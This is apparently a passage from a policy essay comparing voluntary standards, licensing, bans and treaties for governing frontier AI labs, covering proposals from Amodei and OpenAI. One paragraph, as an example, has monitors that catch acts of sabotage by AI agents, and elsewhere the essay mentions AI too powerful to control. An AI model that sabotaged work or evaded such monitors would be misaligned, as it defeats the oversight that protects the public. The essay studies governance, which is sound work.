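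He proposed that each frontier company first give embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they could check its safety practices and training processes and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

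Anthropic committed to the first step, which amounts to a voluntary standard with unusually close inspection. The evaluators verify, report and help assess models, but the company decides whether to stop. The second step could fall anywhere on the range, depending on who enforces the limits. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

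Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators in every frontier lab. It would also limit the speed of self-improvement and tie the pace of development to progress on safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a lab would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

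This goes well beyond the June framework's power over models, and beyond pre-release approval. It is not quite a licence to develop, because a lab could apparently begin training unless a regulator objected. The fifth element is closer to a licence. Amodei would block labs from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He proposes no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency such as CAISI would set. If a lab had to satisfy the agency before passing a threshold, it would in effect need a licence.

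The speed limit deals most directly with automated research. It would make Anthropic's voluntary waiting period a legal requirement. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, with an exemption for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it. In the example, the agents would have to wait until at least 31 May, and perhaps until 30 June, the day before the planned release. The wait would therefore close most of the gap left by a release rule without requiring an agency to approve every experiment.

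A lab could exploit the exemption for safety work because some of that work, such as training a better monitor, uses techniques that may also make a model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, the company decides what counts as safety work. A law would need an outsider to decide, perhaps one of the embedded evaluators.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the programme but doubts that the audits and risk reports would have enough force. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could easily write a risk report that meets the rules but reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and another for its own decisions.

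Amodei and OpenAI also disagree about the states' power to legislate. The Institute for Security and Technology says OpenAI's blueprint would turn state laws into federal law and then stop the states from legislating on the same risks. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that the states can exceed. Congress will probably have to settle this in any serious bill. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats will control both chambers from January and could pass legislation, though the White House may not welcome it.

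### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard can gain legal force without a licensing law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI says in its framework that it draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. If a lab committed in its framework to following a standard on automated research, California could penalise it for breaking that commitment. The lab could avoid this risk by leaving the standard out or describing it vaguely.

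A law can also name a standard directly. When an American federal agency cites a private standard in a rule, it normally has to cite a particular edition, and adopting a later one requires a new rule. This prevents a private committee from changing the law, but it would be awkward for AI, where an edition could be out of date within a year.

The EU uses a less direct method, the presumption of conformity. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard covering a duty in the AI Act. Once the finished standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to have met that duty. Suppose such a standard required monitors that catch 95 of 100 acts of sabotage. A lab whose monitors caught 96 would need no further argument on that point, but one whose monitors caught 90 would have to persuade the Commission that its other safeguards made up the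 difference.

The standard remains voluntary, but most companies would rather follow it than take on that burden. An international standard would qualify only after a European body adopted it.

Governments can also use their buying power. OpenAI's blueprint would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A lab that wanted government contracts would have to accept the evaluation. The ban would restrain a lab less if it used a new model only for its own research.

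Insurers can have a similar effect by refusing to cover companies that ignore a standard, or by charging them more. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed an electrical testing laboratory that became UL, whose safety mark still appears on appliances. This worked partly because fires were common enough for insurers to estimate the risk. Insurers have no comparable record of losses from automated AI research, and the worst losses could exceed what any insurer could pay.

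Courts can use standards too. If a lab's agent damages another company's systems, the victim can argue that a careful lab would have followed the standard. The lab can't rely on common practice to prove it was careful. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although radios were not yet standard in the trade. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from it. OpenAI's blueprint similarly opposes "blanket safe harbors".

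### Whether "not licensing" can stay true

Car safety shows that technical standards are separate from licensing, because governments can enforce the same requirements with or without approving products before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government can order a recall if the cars don't. In the EU, an authority has to approve each type of car before it goes on sale.

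OpenAI can truthfully say that its September standards are not licensing, but it can't promise that they won't become part of a licensing system, because it leaves that decision to governments. The claim that the standards are not licensing is easiest to defend for measurements and incident reports, because a government could require a lab to report how much research its agents do without taking control of that research.

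In November, OpenAI proposed that developers have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. If a government adopted this rule and let each lab decide whether its own demonstration was sufficient, the system would resemble American car certification. If labs needed a certificate from a private assessor, the assessor would have a veto. If they had to convince an agency, the rule would be licensing even if the law called it something else.

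The first version hardly solves the problem the thresholds are meant to address, because a lab in a race would be judging its own safeguards. A government that took the thresholds seriously would therefore have good reason to choose one of the other versions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once favoured the last version. In May 2023, he told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke the rules.

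A standard can be hard to refuse even without a law if access to technology depends on following it. Altman's July proposal for an international forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". A government that depended on American models might have little practical choice but to join.

### The case for stopping at standards

Labs could begin reporting shared measurements within months, while a licensing agency needs a statute, a budget and expert staff. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as slow. But formal standards are slow too. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, and Europe's standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for standards supporting the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. A few companies could write a standard faster, but they would then be setting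 their own rules.

Secrecy is another reason for restraint, because an approval agency would hold details of unreleased models and training methods and so become a target for spies. Mowshowitz reports that labs have not given even the evaluators they invited in the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. However, a voluntary standard needs much of the same access if outsiders are to verify the results. Amodei points out that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, so close inspection of a company with valuable secrets is possible.

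Regulators also make mistakes. They might wrongly delay a model that is good at finding software flaws, leaving defenders without it, or wrongly approve a model and give the public false confidence. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The record of the FAA, which Amodei uses as an example, supports this objection. The agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and two crashes later killed 346 people.

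Labs and agencies both make mistakes, but a second check helps if it is independent. Suppose a lab's tests miss 20% of dangerous models. If an agency runs different tests that also miss 20%, and the errors are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If the agency mostly relies on the lab's results, as the FAA did with Boeing's, about 20% still get through. An approval rule therefore needs an agency that can do its own testing, and CAISI would have to develop that ability.

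A licensing system could in effect ban open models, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. But the best reason to check an open model before release is that it can't be recalled afterward. Approving some open models and refusing others would be fairer than a ban, but neither policy would stop foreign developers from publishing theirs.

Licensing may also protect large companies from competition. Saanya Ojha writes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that "regulate us" is "often the mating call of the scaled incumbent", though she believes Amodei is sincere. Anthropic tries to spare small companies in its June framework, which would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $300 million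 in revenue and $800 million in research spending would therefore be exempt even if its model matched the leaders'. A threshold based on capability alone would cover that company.

### The case for going further

Under a voluntary standard, nobody outside a lab can force the lab to stop. Amodei argues that if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments, that would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic's own promises share this weakness, since Diario TI reports that he presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

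Supporters of voluntary standards can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed important work in 2026 although no law required it. These delays are evidence for their view, but they involve two leading companies under intense public scrutiny. A lab that was months behind and running out of money would have much less reason to wait.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging how substantial a voluntary delay is. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run, and that Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough to begin. The best evidence that the delay is real is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

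An independent auditor could fix part of this without a government veto. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, describes four schemes for developers to pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. In one intermediate scheme, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and the companies all agree to pause if any model fails. This agreement would give the auditor a veto, but a company could leave the scheme, and its members might face antitrust claims for stopping together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

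Some politicians want a ban instead of licensing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar argues that slowing down is not enough if the result is still an AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would spare regulators from judging each safety case, but they would still have to decide which systems counted as superintelligent, possibly before anyone had built one.

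A national ban or licence would not bind other countries, so some advocates want a treaty. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement under which governments would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection applies to a pause by one side, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

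Such a pause would depend on verification. Inspectors can count chips and estimate the size of a training run, but neither measures how much research AI agents are doing. The countries would have to agree on how to measure automated research before they could limit it directly, so supporters of a treaty also have a reason to want the technical standards.
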